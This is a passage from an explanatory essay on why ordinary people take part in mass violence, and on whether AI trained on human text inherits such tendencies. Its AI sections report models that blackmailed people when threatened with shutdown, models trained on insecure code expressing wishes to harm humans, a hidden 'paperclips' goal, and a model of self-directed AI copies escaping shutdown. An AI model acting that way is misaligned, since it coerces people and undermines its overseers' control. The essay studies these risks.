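But the account relies heavily on what violent people say about their motives, and they have an incentive to claim that their victims deserved it. It also fits some kinds of mass harm poorly. Slave owners and colonists often wanted labour or land, and could get it without being angry at the people they harmed.

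The two accounts lead to different predictions about dehumanisation. If conscience restrains violence, seeing a victim as less than human should weaken that restraint and make any kind of harm easier. But dehumanisation shouldn't help if people are violent because their conscience demands it, since they wouldn't think a victim without a human mind could deserve punishment or understand it.

### Breaking a stranger's thumb

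In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested these predictions in five online experiments with Americans. They measured dehumanisation by asking how capable the victims were of making plans, feeling pain, and having emotions such as love and hatred. They called violence instrumental if the harm was a means to something else, and moral if the victim seemed to deserve it.

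The first two experiments compared attitudes. People who attributed less of a human mind to sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of sweatshops and animal experiments (a correlation of −0.39). For murderers and enemy soldiers, attributing less of a human mind had practically no relation to approval of killing them (−0.01). Similarly, people who thought Iraqi civilians less human were more willing to accept drone strikes that killed them, but approval of strikes on terrorists had no significant relation to how human the terrorists seemed.

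In the third experiment, participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some would receive $2 million for it, while others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. The description of him also varied. Some participants read only that he was a man, and others that he was John, aged 29, ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. The table gives their average willingness on a scale from 1 to 7:

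| Reason to break his thumb | "A man" | John |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| He recruits women into prostitution | 4.04 | 4.13 |

Knowing more about John made people less willing to hurt him for money, but no less willing to punish him. This is the most direct test of the prediction, but its result is fairly weak, since the difference between the two rows fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.086). Leaving out a person's name and character is also much milder than calling him vermin.

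In the last two experiments, some participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin. Those who imagined doing it for $10 rated the stranger as less human than those who imagined no harm did, but those who imagined punishing an evil stranger did not. People attribute less of a mind to someone who is asleep, yet when the stranger was asleep, imagining the punishment led participants to rate him as more human. Rai and colleagues suggest that people who want to punish need a victim who can understand why.

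FORRT's *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, an entry in a register of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, from 2024. However, the participants were answering a questionnaire for 25 cents and did not physically hurt anyone. The results support Fiske and Rai's prediction about punishment and fit Bandura's account of harm done for gain.

Both kinds of motive could operate in the same genocide. Rai and colleagues suggest that when the Nazis compared Jews to rats, they may have mainly reduced the German public's sympathy rather than increased Nazi officials' hatred. If so, moral disengagement matters most among the many people who help or look away.

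### Is dehumanisation more than dislike?

In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2021), the psychologist Harriet Over doubts that perpetrators see their victims as less than human. She points out that the same Nazi texts described Jews both as parasites and as swindlers, thieves and slanderers. Only humans can be swindlers, so the writers must at some level have thought of their victims as human. Comparing people to animals isn't always an insult, either. Propagandists in Rwanda compared the Tutsi to snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag.

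In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over also doubts that seeing people as less than human leads to harm. She argues that it is not enough to cause harm, since people cherish their pets, and not necessary, since people often attack a group for supposed human faults such as cunning and disloyalty. In her view, comparing people to rats is one of several ways to make them seem threatening, low in status and all alike.

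On this view, psychologists may have been measuring ordinary dislike. Some of them treat the belief that outsiders feel less guilt as a subtle form of dehumanisation. But guilt leads people to make amends, so this belief may only mean that outsiders seem less nice. Over proposes asking about spite and jealousy as well. People should attribute less spite and jealousy to outsiders if they see them as less human, but more if they merely dislike them.

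Researchers who study dehumanisation replied that Over had misdescribed their theories. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, accuse her of attacking a straw man and deny that any psychological account treats dehumanisation as a complete denial of humanity. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, also think she exaggerates what the theories claim, but welcome the questions she raises. Over answered that some of her critics now say people dehumanise outsiders only sometimes, and occasionally dehumanise their own group or themselves. She challenged these critics to say what evidence would prove them wrong.

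The best evidence against her view comes from *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025), which combined 88 papers and data sets covering about 128,000 participants. Support for violence correlated at 0.35 with dehumanisation and 0.16 with dislike. Dislike no longer predicted support for violence once the analysis accounted for dehumanisation.

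Most of those studies had measured dislike only as coldness towards a group, which might miss intense hatred. Landry and colleagues therefore surveyed another 3,773 people, including Russians and Ukrainians during their war and Israelis and Palestinians in November 2023. They also asked about anger, disgust and hatred, and whether the other group was immoral. Dehumanisation still predicted support for violence in all seven samples. The researchers asked 1,180 people who had rated another group's humanity at 70 or less out of 100 what they meant, and 59 per cent said they meant it literally.

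These results make it hard to argue that dehumanisation is just another name for dislike. They are weaker evidence that it causes violence, because they concern what people support rather than what they do, and a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation. In an experiment with 753 Americans, an article and video about Russian soldiers' remorse reduced support for war crimes against them by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale. But it also reduced dislike of the soldiers, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of dehumanisation and dislike.

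The results also don't show whether Bandura is right or Fiske and Rai are. Rai and colleagues asked whether the victims could think and feel, while Landry and colleagues asked whether they were fully human. Someone can believe that the enemy thinks and feels but is depraved beyond hope of change. That belief might remove a restraint on killing, as Bandura thought, or make killing seem like a duty, and Landry and colleagues' results are consistent with both possibilities.

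### Many small contributions

When organisers divide mass harm into many small jobs, each person can hold somebody else responsible. In American executions, guards point to the judges and juries. According to Bandura, jurors tend to think that their instructions required the sentence, that appeal judges will make the real decision, or that the prisoner will grow old on death row. A retiring warden thought there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws to decide who would carry them out.

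In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, participants chose stronger fake electric shocks when they shared responsibility for the punishment than when each was responsible alone. They also chose stronger shocks for people they had heard described as a rotten, animalistic bunch, though Landry and colleagues object that this description probably made participants dislike those people as well.

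Dividing the work can also make each contribution seem too small to matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each used to torture one victim, but who now each press a button that increases the pain of all the victims by an amount too small to notice. The victims suffer as much as before, yet every torturer can truthfully say he made nobody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other people's acts. A clerk might also argue that someone else would do his job if he left. This may be true of each clerk, but the work would stop if they all left.

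Organisers can also introduce people to harm gradually. Under the dictatorship that ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974, the military police trained some conscripts as torturers. The psychologist Mika Haritos-Fatouros found that these conscripts first took food to prisoners, then stood guard while others tortured them, then joined in group beatings, and only later tortured prisoners themselves. Their officers also brutalised them during training, so the gradual steps were not the only cause. A member of an American execution team described a similar change. His first execution upset him but the next two or three didn't, and he told researchers that his lack of reaction had affected him.

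People may also go along because they wrongly think nobody else has doubts, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that many white Americans in the 1960s overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. At Józefów, the policemen who pleaded weakness hid any moral objection from comrades who might have shared it.

Correcting such mistakes can change what people do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported in 2020 that most young married men in their sample in Saudi Arabia supported women's right to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told some of the men the true figure, and 32 per cent of those men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Opposing a massacre is much more dangerous than signing up for a service, so fear may keep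 people silent even when they know others agree.

### One person's threshold

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on what people see others do. In his model, each person in a crowd has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join. Suppose that 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99:

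1. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window.
2. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins in.
3. The person with a threshold of 2 now sees two rioters and joins in.
4. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a lone rioter, so the riot stops there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet a newspaper would report a violent mob in the first case and a single troublemaker among peaceful citizens in the second.

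A crowd whose members are on average much readier to riot can even riot less. If one person has a threshold of 0 and the other 99 all have a threshold of 2, the average is below 2, but the riot again stops at one person. Similarly, a massacre could happen in one town but not in another whose inhabitants are equally decent. We therefore can't infer what a group will do from the average character of its members, or their character from what the group did.

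Granovetter found a similar jump when the thresholds followed a bell curve rather than such a neat sequence. In a crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25, about four people riot if the standard deviation is 12, but practically all of them riot if it is 13.

The political scientist Lee Ann Fujii interviewed people who had taken part in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Some had joined in killings when they were with a group but had helped Tutsi when they were alone. Their characters can't have changed each time, which suggests that being in the group influenced what they did.

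The model treats thresholds as fixed, although a speech might lower them and the arrival of the police might raise them. It also assumes that everyone can see the whole crowd and is influenced equally by each person in it, though Granovetter acknowledged that people are more influenced by their friends. A threshold also doesn't measure virtue, since someone may stay out of a riot only from fear of arrest.

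Large crowds are also less sensitive to one person than the example suggests. In a crowd of 1,000 with ten people at each threshold from 0 to 99, changing one person's threshold from 1 to 2 makes no difference. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, and a researcher who works them out from who joined can explain almost any result.

The model fits riots better than organised killing, in which officials assign people to tasks and can punish those who refuse. It may describe refusal in Reserve Police Battalion 101 better than participation, because the men already had their orders and had to decide whether to join the few who refused.

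### Refusing and rescuing

Some people who take part in killing can't put it out of their minds afterward. *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars* (2021), a study of trauma among execution team members, draws on three earlier publications and concludes that the execution procedure only partly protects officers from stress. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that two members of South Carolina's execution team sued the state's corrections department for pressuring them to take part without mental health support. Both men have post-traumatic stress disorder and depression.

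Contact with prisoners can make execution work harder. Officers may come to see a condemned man as a friend, or know other prisoners who did something worse and are serving life sentences. Rehearsals can also affect staff. In Nevada, officers practised on a colleague, Catarino Escobar, handcuffing him and leading him into the gas chamber. NPR (2022) describes several execution workers whom the job harmed, including Escobar. Some of them changed their politics. Such interviews can't show how common these reactions are, but they suggest that moral disengagement can last long enough for people to do the work, even if it fails later.

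Most research on rescue concerns people who helped Jews during the Holocaust. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 rescuers and 126 people who had not rescued anyone. The rescuers more often felt responsible for people outside their own group, and more often remembered parents who explained rules instead of relying on punishment. But the rescuers were describing their childhoods some 40 years after the war, and having been rescuers may have affected what they remembered.

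Opportunity mattered as well as character. About two-thirds of the rescuers the Oliners interviewed had first helped because someone asked them to. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the interviews in 2000 and found that most people who were asked to help had agreed. But asking the wrong person could be fatal, so people in hiding presumably asked those they had reason to trust, and the finding doesn't show that anyone would have agreed.

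Robert Braun's evidence relies less on memory. In a 2016 study covering 93 per cent of Dutch Jews, he reported that Jews were more likely to evade deportation if they lived near a church of the local religious minority. That minority was Catholic in some areas and Protestant in others, so the effect can't come from one denomination being kinder. Braun thinks that minority congregations had more sympathy for another threatened group, and that their close ties made it easier to organise in secret. Loyalty, which had helped to keep the policemen at Józefów shooting, helped these congregations to hide strangers.

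Refusal can also mean stopping others. In March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Hugh Thompson, an army helicopter pilot, saw the killings and landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers. He told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers, arranged for helicopters to fly the villagers to safety, and reported what he had seen.

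Thompson's situation made it easier for him to intervene. He was not under the command of the officers on the ground, and he had not taken part in the killing, so he had no earlier act to justify. But senior officers also flew over the area that morning and did not stop the killing, so his position can't be the whole explanation. Bandura cited him as someone who acted because he saw the villagers as fellow human beings. Fiske and Rai could also cite him, because he was ready to shoot soldiers on his own side to do what he thought was right.

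## Why might AI trained on human behaviour inherit these tendencies, or not?

A language model could pick up either half of the goodness paradox from human text, or both. There are fairly good arguments that models inherit human patterns of behaviour, but much weaker ones that they inherit human motives. Groups of AI agents might also do harm without inheriting anything from people.

### Motive, pattern and structure

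A motive is a lasting goal, such as wanting one's own group to come out ahead. A behavioural pattern is a way of responding to a situation, such as carrying on with a harmful task once somebody else accepts responsibility, and it needs no lasting goal behind it. A social structure is an arrangement that can produce harm even when each member is decent, for instance by dividing the work into small jobs. Each would leave different evidence:

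| Inherited | Human example | Evidence that would show it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Eichmann's commitment to his cause | The behaviour persists in unfamiliar settings, even when it gets in the way of the assigned task, and researchers can find and alter something inside the model that drives it |
| Pattern | Milgram's participants going on to 450 volts | The behaviour rises and falls with the same conditions as in people, and weakens in a model whose training text left it out |
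| Structure | An execution team in which each officer straps down one part of the body | Agents that refuse a whole task do it when the work is divided, and rearranging the same agents changes the result |

Evidence of a pattern in behaviour is the easiest to collect, but it is weak evidence of a motive. A model that divides money as Tajfel's schoolboys did may only be continuing a familiar kind of text. To find a motive, researchers would also have to look inside the model. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes patterns of activity in a model's neural network that control its character traits. This is the right sort of evidence, though a trait such as flattery isn't necessarily a goal.

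Harm that comes from a social structure depends least on whether AI was trained on human text. In Granovetter's model, for example, a crowd's behaviour depends on people's thresholds for joining it, wherever those thresholds came from. A company that organises its AI agents into departments and chains of command would itself supply the structure.

### Coercion in the training text

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts text more accurately, whether that text is admirable or vile. To predict the next line of a blackmail note or a general's order, a model has to capture how people write them.

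Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, apply this to reports of models that threatened or blackmailed people in tests. They use an earlier theory by Alan Fiske, who co-wrote *Virtuous Violence*. The theory divides human relationships into four kinds: sharing freely within a group, deferring to a superior, keeping things even between equals, and trading at a price. Blackmail combines two of these, because the blackmailer has power over the victim, like a superior, and names a price, like a trader. Sornette and colleagues place it on a continuum with ultimatums, debt traps and treaties imposed on weaker countries, all of which are common in the historical and political text that models learn from.

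People who expect AI to inherit these tendencies accept that most human-written training text is cooperative, since most human dealings are routine and neither side is desperate. Models are therefore helpful by default. But when a test gives a model power over someone, few alternatives and a threat to its continued operation, coercion becomes a more likely continuation, because people in such positions have often used it. Post-training with human feedback, in which developers reward the responses people prefer, makes coercion less likely in familiar settings. On this view, post-training changes how likely each pattern is without removing any.

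Sornette and colleagues offer an argument, not an experiment, and they wrote it after the blackmail reports it explains. If calm produces cooperation and pressure sometimes produces coercion, almost any result will fit the theory. It would be more convincing if it predicted which kinds of unequal power bring out coercion. They also call the hope of fully eliminating such behaviour "largely illusory", which is stronger than their argument supports because, as they acknowledge, a model can represent a strategy without using it.

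They say that AI can behave dangerously just by applying familiar human strategies faster and on a larger scale, without being sentient or having alien goals.

### The assistant as a character

A model that has only been pretrained can continue a saint's diary or a murderer's. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, that character's traits largely determine how the AI behaves.

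On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts out treating the Assistant as an honest programmer with a probability of 98 per cent and a malicious one with a probability of 2 per cent. An honest programmer writes insecure code unasked 5 per cent of the time, and a malicious one 80 per cent. If developers train the model on one example of insecure code, the odds of malice become:

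(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.98 × 0.05) = 0.33, or a probability of about 25 per cent

A second example raises the probability to 84 per cent. The model may then write other things that a malicious person would write. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why models trained on insecure code have expressed a wish to harm humans. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have supplied it, so the examples would not be evidence of malice. Models trained with such a request in the prompt did not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat all post-training as this kind of updating, so the calculation only illustrates the idea.

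Models therefore pick up human traits that tend to occur together in the people and characters they have read about. By the same reasoning, training a model to follow every instruction without question might also give it other traits of people who do that. Marks and colleagues report that the Assistant's internal representation lies close to those of helpful, professional people. But helpful, professional people can also contribute to large-scale harm, as a clerk does by keeping accurate deportation lists.

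Some of the characters a model learns from its training text aren't human. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning so that it mentioned hiding a secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example from discussions of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged it. A model that seems to have inherited a human motive can therefore be playing a role from stories about machines.

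Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one view, the underlying model is only a simulator and any goals belong to the character. On another, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them, in which case human psychology would be a poor guide. Neural networks have learned to win at chess and Go without copying human games, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without human text. Longer post-training could produce more of this behaviour in language models. The researchers' impression is that their account remained useful as post-training grew in 2025, but they did not measure this.

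### No kin, no body, no executed ancestors

The evolutionary accounts of human aggression don't apply to language models, which have no relatives to favour, no territory to win and no ancestors who were killed for disobedience. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a desire to dominate is typical of systems that evolved by natural selection, whereas developers select AI for being useful. Drawing on the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, the paper concludes that selection for usefulness would not give AI a wish to enslave or exterminate people. If anything, it makes AI submissive and too eager to please, and the paper treats chatbots that confirm vulnerable users' delusions as a greater concern.

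This is a good argument against an inherited motive, but a weaker one against inherited patterns, because a model can learn from text what it didn't get from evolution. For example, when asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about what "our ancestors" needed. Submissiveness also offers little reassurance about mass harm, since most people who help carry it out, by keeping the lists or driving the trains, aren't trying to dominate anyone. A system that is eager to please may help a user who wants something terrible.

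A model that has learned the excuses of Reserve Police Battalion 101 has probably also learned how historians and survivors condemn them. But it may reproduce the condemnation when asked for its opinion and the excuses when given a role like the policemen's. People show a similar gap between judgement and behaviour. The students Milgram consulted expected almost nobody to reach 450 volts, yet most participants in his first experiment did, so disapproval from outside a situation is poor evidence of what someone will do in it.

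Developers can influence which behaviours a model learns from text. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and others in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse. The result also supports the claim that models learn behaviour from text.

Famous experiments are also hard to use as tests, because textbooks have described Milgram's shocks and Tajfel's groups so often that a model may recognise the set-up and repeat a familiar story. This could make the model look obedient, because most of Milgram's participants went on past 300 volts, or defiant, because the moral of the story is well known. Researchers can reduce the problem by inventing scenarios that don't resemble any published study. Even when a model is only playing a role, its behaviour can do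 harm, since an AI agent playing a blackmailer can send a real threat if it is connected to a real email account.

### What human kindness tells us about AI

Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced people who are often kind. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* argues that this gives some reason for hope about AI. The essay acknowledges that the argument is weaker because humans are judging niceness by human standards.

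Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks human kindness is weak evidence that AI will be kind. He points out in *Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022) that kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but that there are other ways to do this. An AI could build a record of honesty, or make its reasoning easy to inspect, without caring about anyone. Human kindness also depends on many details, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating people notice, and these could differ in another kind of mind.

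Human empathy may depend on people understanding others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain can easily become painful. An AI with a different design might understand pain well without feeling any pull to relieve it. Soares also suspects that an AI able to examine its own goals might notice that its kindness was inconsistent, for instance because it covered only people it could see, and resolve the inconsistency by discarding the kindness.

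In the *niceness is unnatural* discussion on the forum LessWrong, several commenters agreed that rerunning something like evolution would be a bad way to make AI kind. They replied that this isn't necessary, because engineers could study how social instincts work in people and build something suitable directly. One commenter preferred "contingent" to "unnatural", since kindness appears often in nature.

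Soares's argument is strongest against the hope that an AI will become kind simply because training rewards kindness. Language models could also become kind by learning from text that kind people wrote. But learning to talk like kind people doesn't necessarily give a model their motives, which are what Soares is asking about.

Even an AI that copied humans perfectly might not be safe. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, because some humans are sociopaths or sadists. The goodness paradox broadens the problem, because people who are neither have also helped carry out massacres.

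### Is post-training a kind of domestication?

Several writers have compared AI training with animal breeding. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technologist who spent much of his career at IBM, calls post-training a domestication phase. He argues that it makes AI "livable" without making it smarter in a narrow technical sense, just as early dogs became more attentive and less threatening to people. The comparison also appears in a dispute about whether AI could evolve out of control. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites a paper titled "Domesticated, not feral" and a reply to Boudry that calls the threat of evolvable AI too serious to leave to intuition.

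The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* gives the fullest version of the comparison. Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time to improve its output. The essay argues that developers, like breeders, choose both the environment and the behaviour they reward. It presents dogs as a somewhat reassuring precedent, since many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the breeds that do were bred for aggression.

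Wrangham's work suggests a less reassuring comparison. Discover's *Humans Domesticated Dogs And Cows. We May Have Also Domesticated Ourselves* describes humans as "domesticates with a murder habit", and post-training might produce something similar. A person rating a single reply can easily spot an insult or a threat, much as the fox breeders could see an animal snap at a glove. The rater is less likely to spot a harmful plan spread over a hundred steps that each look like ordinary work. Training against visible outbursts could then produce a polite system that still carries out planned harm.

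Nobody appears to have tested this, and the analogy breaks down in several places:

- Nobody has shown that a language model has separate mechanisms for hostile replies and harmful plans, like the partly separate brain circuits for reactive and proactive aggression. If it uses the same ones for both, training against hostility should reduce both.
- Post-training may reward skilful planning, but it need not reward harmful planning, as the killing of bullies may have done. Developers can also penalise harmful plans when they find them.
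- Breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear by chance, while gradient descent adjusts the parameters directly. It can also give a model a concept of human welfare, though having the concept doesn't guarantee acting on it.
- A wild fox has a temper for breeders to weaken. On the persona account, a pretrained model has no single temper, only a range of characters to select from.
- Developers stand outside the population they are shaping, so post-training is closer to farmers' breeding than to self-domestication.

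Researchers could test the central claim by taking two copies of a pretrained model, training one to avoid hostile replies and the other on something neutral such as formatting, and giving both the same long tasks with opportunities for planned harm. If the polite copy planned as much harm as the other, the analogy would gain support. If it planned much less, that would suggest that training against outbursts reduces planned harm in AI more than Wrangham thinks selection against outbursts did in humans.

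### Competition among AI systems

Natural selection could also act on AI systems themselves. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that it would favour selfish ones. He calls a system selfish if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Evolution by natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. It doesn't require genes, and the Price equation, a mathematical description of evolution, doesn't refer to them. Hendrycks thinks AI will meet all three conditions as companies copy and modify whichever systems succeed.

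He gives the example of two business agents. One must never break the law, while the other may risk getting caught as long as the fines do not exceed the profits. The less scrupulous agent has all the law-abiding one's options and more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. A developer who builds a scrupulous system doesn't solve the problem if competitors sell unscrupulous ones.

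This argument implies that competition could favour ruthlessness even in AI systems that weren't trained on human text. Hendrycks also thinks that the processes that made humans cooperative could work against us. AI systems might return favours only while humans had something useful to offer. If groups of AI systems competed, selection might favour loyalty within each group and hostility towards humans as outsiders, similar to the pattern in Choi and Bowles's model of human groups.

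Whether AIs inherit these tendencies depends largely on who selects them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a process in which humans control which programs multiply, while the programs determine what their successors are like. This gives people more control than they have over wild animals. But people can select only for what they notice, and Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful also helps a product to spread. A product that is useful to its buyer can also harm other people, and some buyers want one that does.

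*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a less one-sided result than Hendrycks does. In its model, selection can favour a mixture of aligned behaviour, which benefits humans, and self-directed behaviour, because alignment works as a hedge against risks that strike many systems at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that good and bad years are equally common, and that in bad years people shut down most of the self-directed copies of an AI system. The table shows how the number of copies changes:

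| Behaviour of the copies | Good year | Bad year | After one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | × 3 | × 0.1 | × 0.3 |
| All aligned | × 1.2 | × 1.2 | × 1.44 |
| One in five self-directed each year | × 1.56 | × 0.98 | × 1.53 |

Self-directed copies do better in an average year, multiplying by 1.55 compared with 1.2 for the others, but a single bad year nearly wipes them out. A mixture of self-directed and other copies grows fastest in the long run. This mixed population would behave well most of the time, which could make the remaining harm harder to notice.

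The hedge works only if people shut down the right copies. If they couldn't tell the two kinds apart and shut down both equally, alignment would have no advantage in this example. The paper likewise finds that selection favours no alignment when targeting is too inaccurate. Hunter-gatherers who killed bullies also had to identify the right people. One of the remedies Hendrycks considers more promising is a version of Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy, in which cooperative AI systems band together to restrain selfish ones. Boehm's foragers had the advantage of living beside the man they were judging and knowing his temper well.

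## Do language models favour their own group?

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 language models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". The models, like people, wrote more kindly about their own group than about others. In experiments published in 2026, models could also share points, give compliments and choose whose answer to adopt. Most models favour their own group in these tests, but they mainly copy what they have seen the group do. Some of the newest models split points evenly until they see others show favouritism.

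### Favouritism that an audit misses

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) gave each of 20 AI agents one of two meaningless group names, Kappa or Tilon. On each of 500 turns, the simulation paired one agent with another at random. The first agent could compliment its partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, make a neutral remark, criticise, or gossip about a third agent. Every agent had a trust score from 0 to 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5. A compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, while a neutral remark left it unchanged. Lee ran the simulation with six small open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times in each condition.

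When the prompt stated both agents' groups, all six models treated their own group better. By the end, agents trusted their own group more, by an average of 0.014 (OLMo) to 0.100 (Qwen3). In one pair of turns, a Qwen3 agent with the personality "diplomatic and fair" trusted two partners equally, but it complimented the one from its own group and gave the other a neutral greeting.

Lee reports effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of 0.84 to 4.52, which can't be compared with the average of 0.32 in experiments on people because Lee divided each difference by how much it varied between repeated runs of the simulation, not by how much individuals vary. The trust scores also depend on the simulation's rules. The agents' choices are easier to interpret. For example, Llama agents complimented members of their own group 11.9 percentage points more often than members of the other group.

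An ordinary audit would miss this because it counts agents' actions without separating them by recipient. Suppose an agent meets 50 members of each group and gives 80 compliments. The audit would count 80 whether the agent gave 40 to each group or 45 to its own and 35 to the other. In Lee's runs, showing the labels changed the share of each type of action by at most 0.6 percentage points for Llama, and no model criticised or gossiped more. Lee therefore recommends that auditors check which groups end up with more trust, work or resources.

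Favouritism disappeared when Lee hid the group labels, but the agents then could not tell which group a partner belonged to, so they could hardly have favoured anyone. Lee compares the result with the finding that a group affects people's behaviour only when something reminds them of it. A better test mentioned only the groups of the agent and its current partner, which cut the number of labels per turn from 21 to two. The models kept 34 to 80 per cent of their bias.

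Lee's prompt assigned the groups without mentioning an experiment, but two meaningless group names might be enough for a model to recognise a minimal-group study. Lee did test whether the models were following an implied instruction to take sides. When they were told outright that the groups were competing, effect sizes shrank in four of the six models, which counts against this explanation. However, three of those four complimented nearly everyone under the new prompt, so any difference between groups could only be small.

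### When giving has a cost

In another 2026 paper, Lee sorted agents into arbitrary groups, had them divide resources once, and again reported a human-like bias. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, objects that agents in such tests lose nothing by giving. Tajfel's schoolboys couldn't keep any of the money either, so the tests follow his original experiment, but they may not show much about what agents do when they have something to lose.

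Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and had each agent divide 10 points between a member of each group. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, and measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own group minus the points it gave the other. In GPT-5.6-terra, the label alone added 9.57 points of favouritism when agents couldn't keep any points for themselves, and 2.25 when they could. Across the twelve OpenAI models with a large label effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when agents could keep points.

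Part of this fall occurs because agents that keep points have fewer to divide. In one test, they kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6. Assuming they were even-handed without labels, they split the other six points about 4.3 to 1.7 in favour of their own group, which still got 72 per cent of what they gave away.

Chen had the agents play ten rounds and gave each a log of its dealings with the others. When agents could keep points, this history added more favouritism than the group label did in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, and in 11 of them it added about 3.5 to 8 points. Agents also favoured newcomers who carried their group's label but had never played.

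With the labels hidden, agents who had played together still favoured members of their own group. When Chen gave the same candidates new names, the favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, because the agents had been recognising individuals from the log rather than showing a lasting attachment to the group.

### Copying the group

Chen then replaced the real logs with invented ones. The table shows favouritism in five models when they could keep points and the labels were hidden. A negative number means agents gave more to the other group.

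| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Groups favour themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

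All 18 models favoured the other group after seeing their own group favour it. Loyalty can't easily explain this. Nor can the possibility that the models recognised the experiment, since a model repeating the textbook result would favour its own group. The behaviour looks like a learned pattern rather than a lasting motive to help one's own group.

Chen calls the pattern conformity. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that it follows other agents' behaviour in particular, rather than continuing any regular sequence, such as a log in which Blue always gives to Gold. Astra's favouritism was 5.0 points when the log showed only other agents' favouritism, but 0.2 when it showed only Astra's own. In live games, Astra had split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so there was no favouritism for it to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism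 towards its own.

The last column of the table shows whether a partner's own record matters more than the group's. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest did the opposite. The stronger models resemble people in repeated trust games, who mostly respond to what a partner does.

These results depend partly on wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, GPT-4.1-mini's history effect fell from 3.77 points to −0.10. Chen makes the strong version of the claim only for nine models that kept the effect under every wording.

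Agents can also learn favouritism without any human text. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that began with no knowledge and learned from images and rewards. They came to favour one group over another that differed only in colour, because its colour was familiar and they associated it with reward. Enough good experiences with the other group overcame the bias, though unlearning it took longer than learning it.

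### Following one's own group into error

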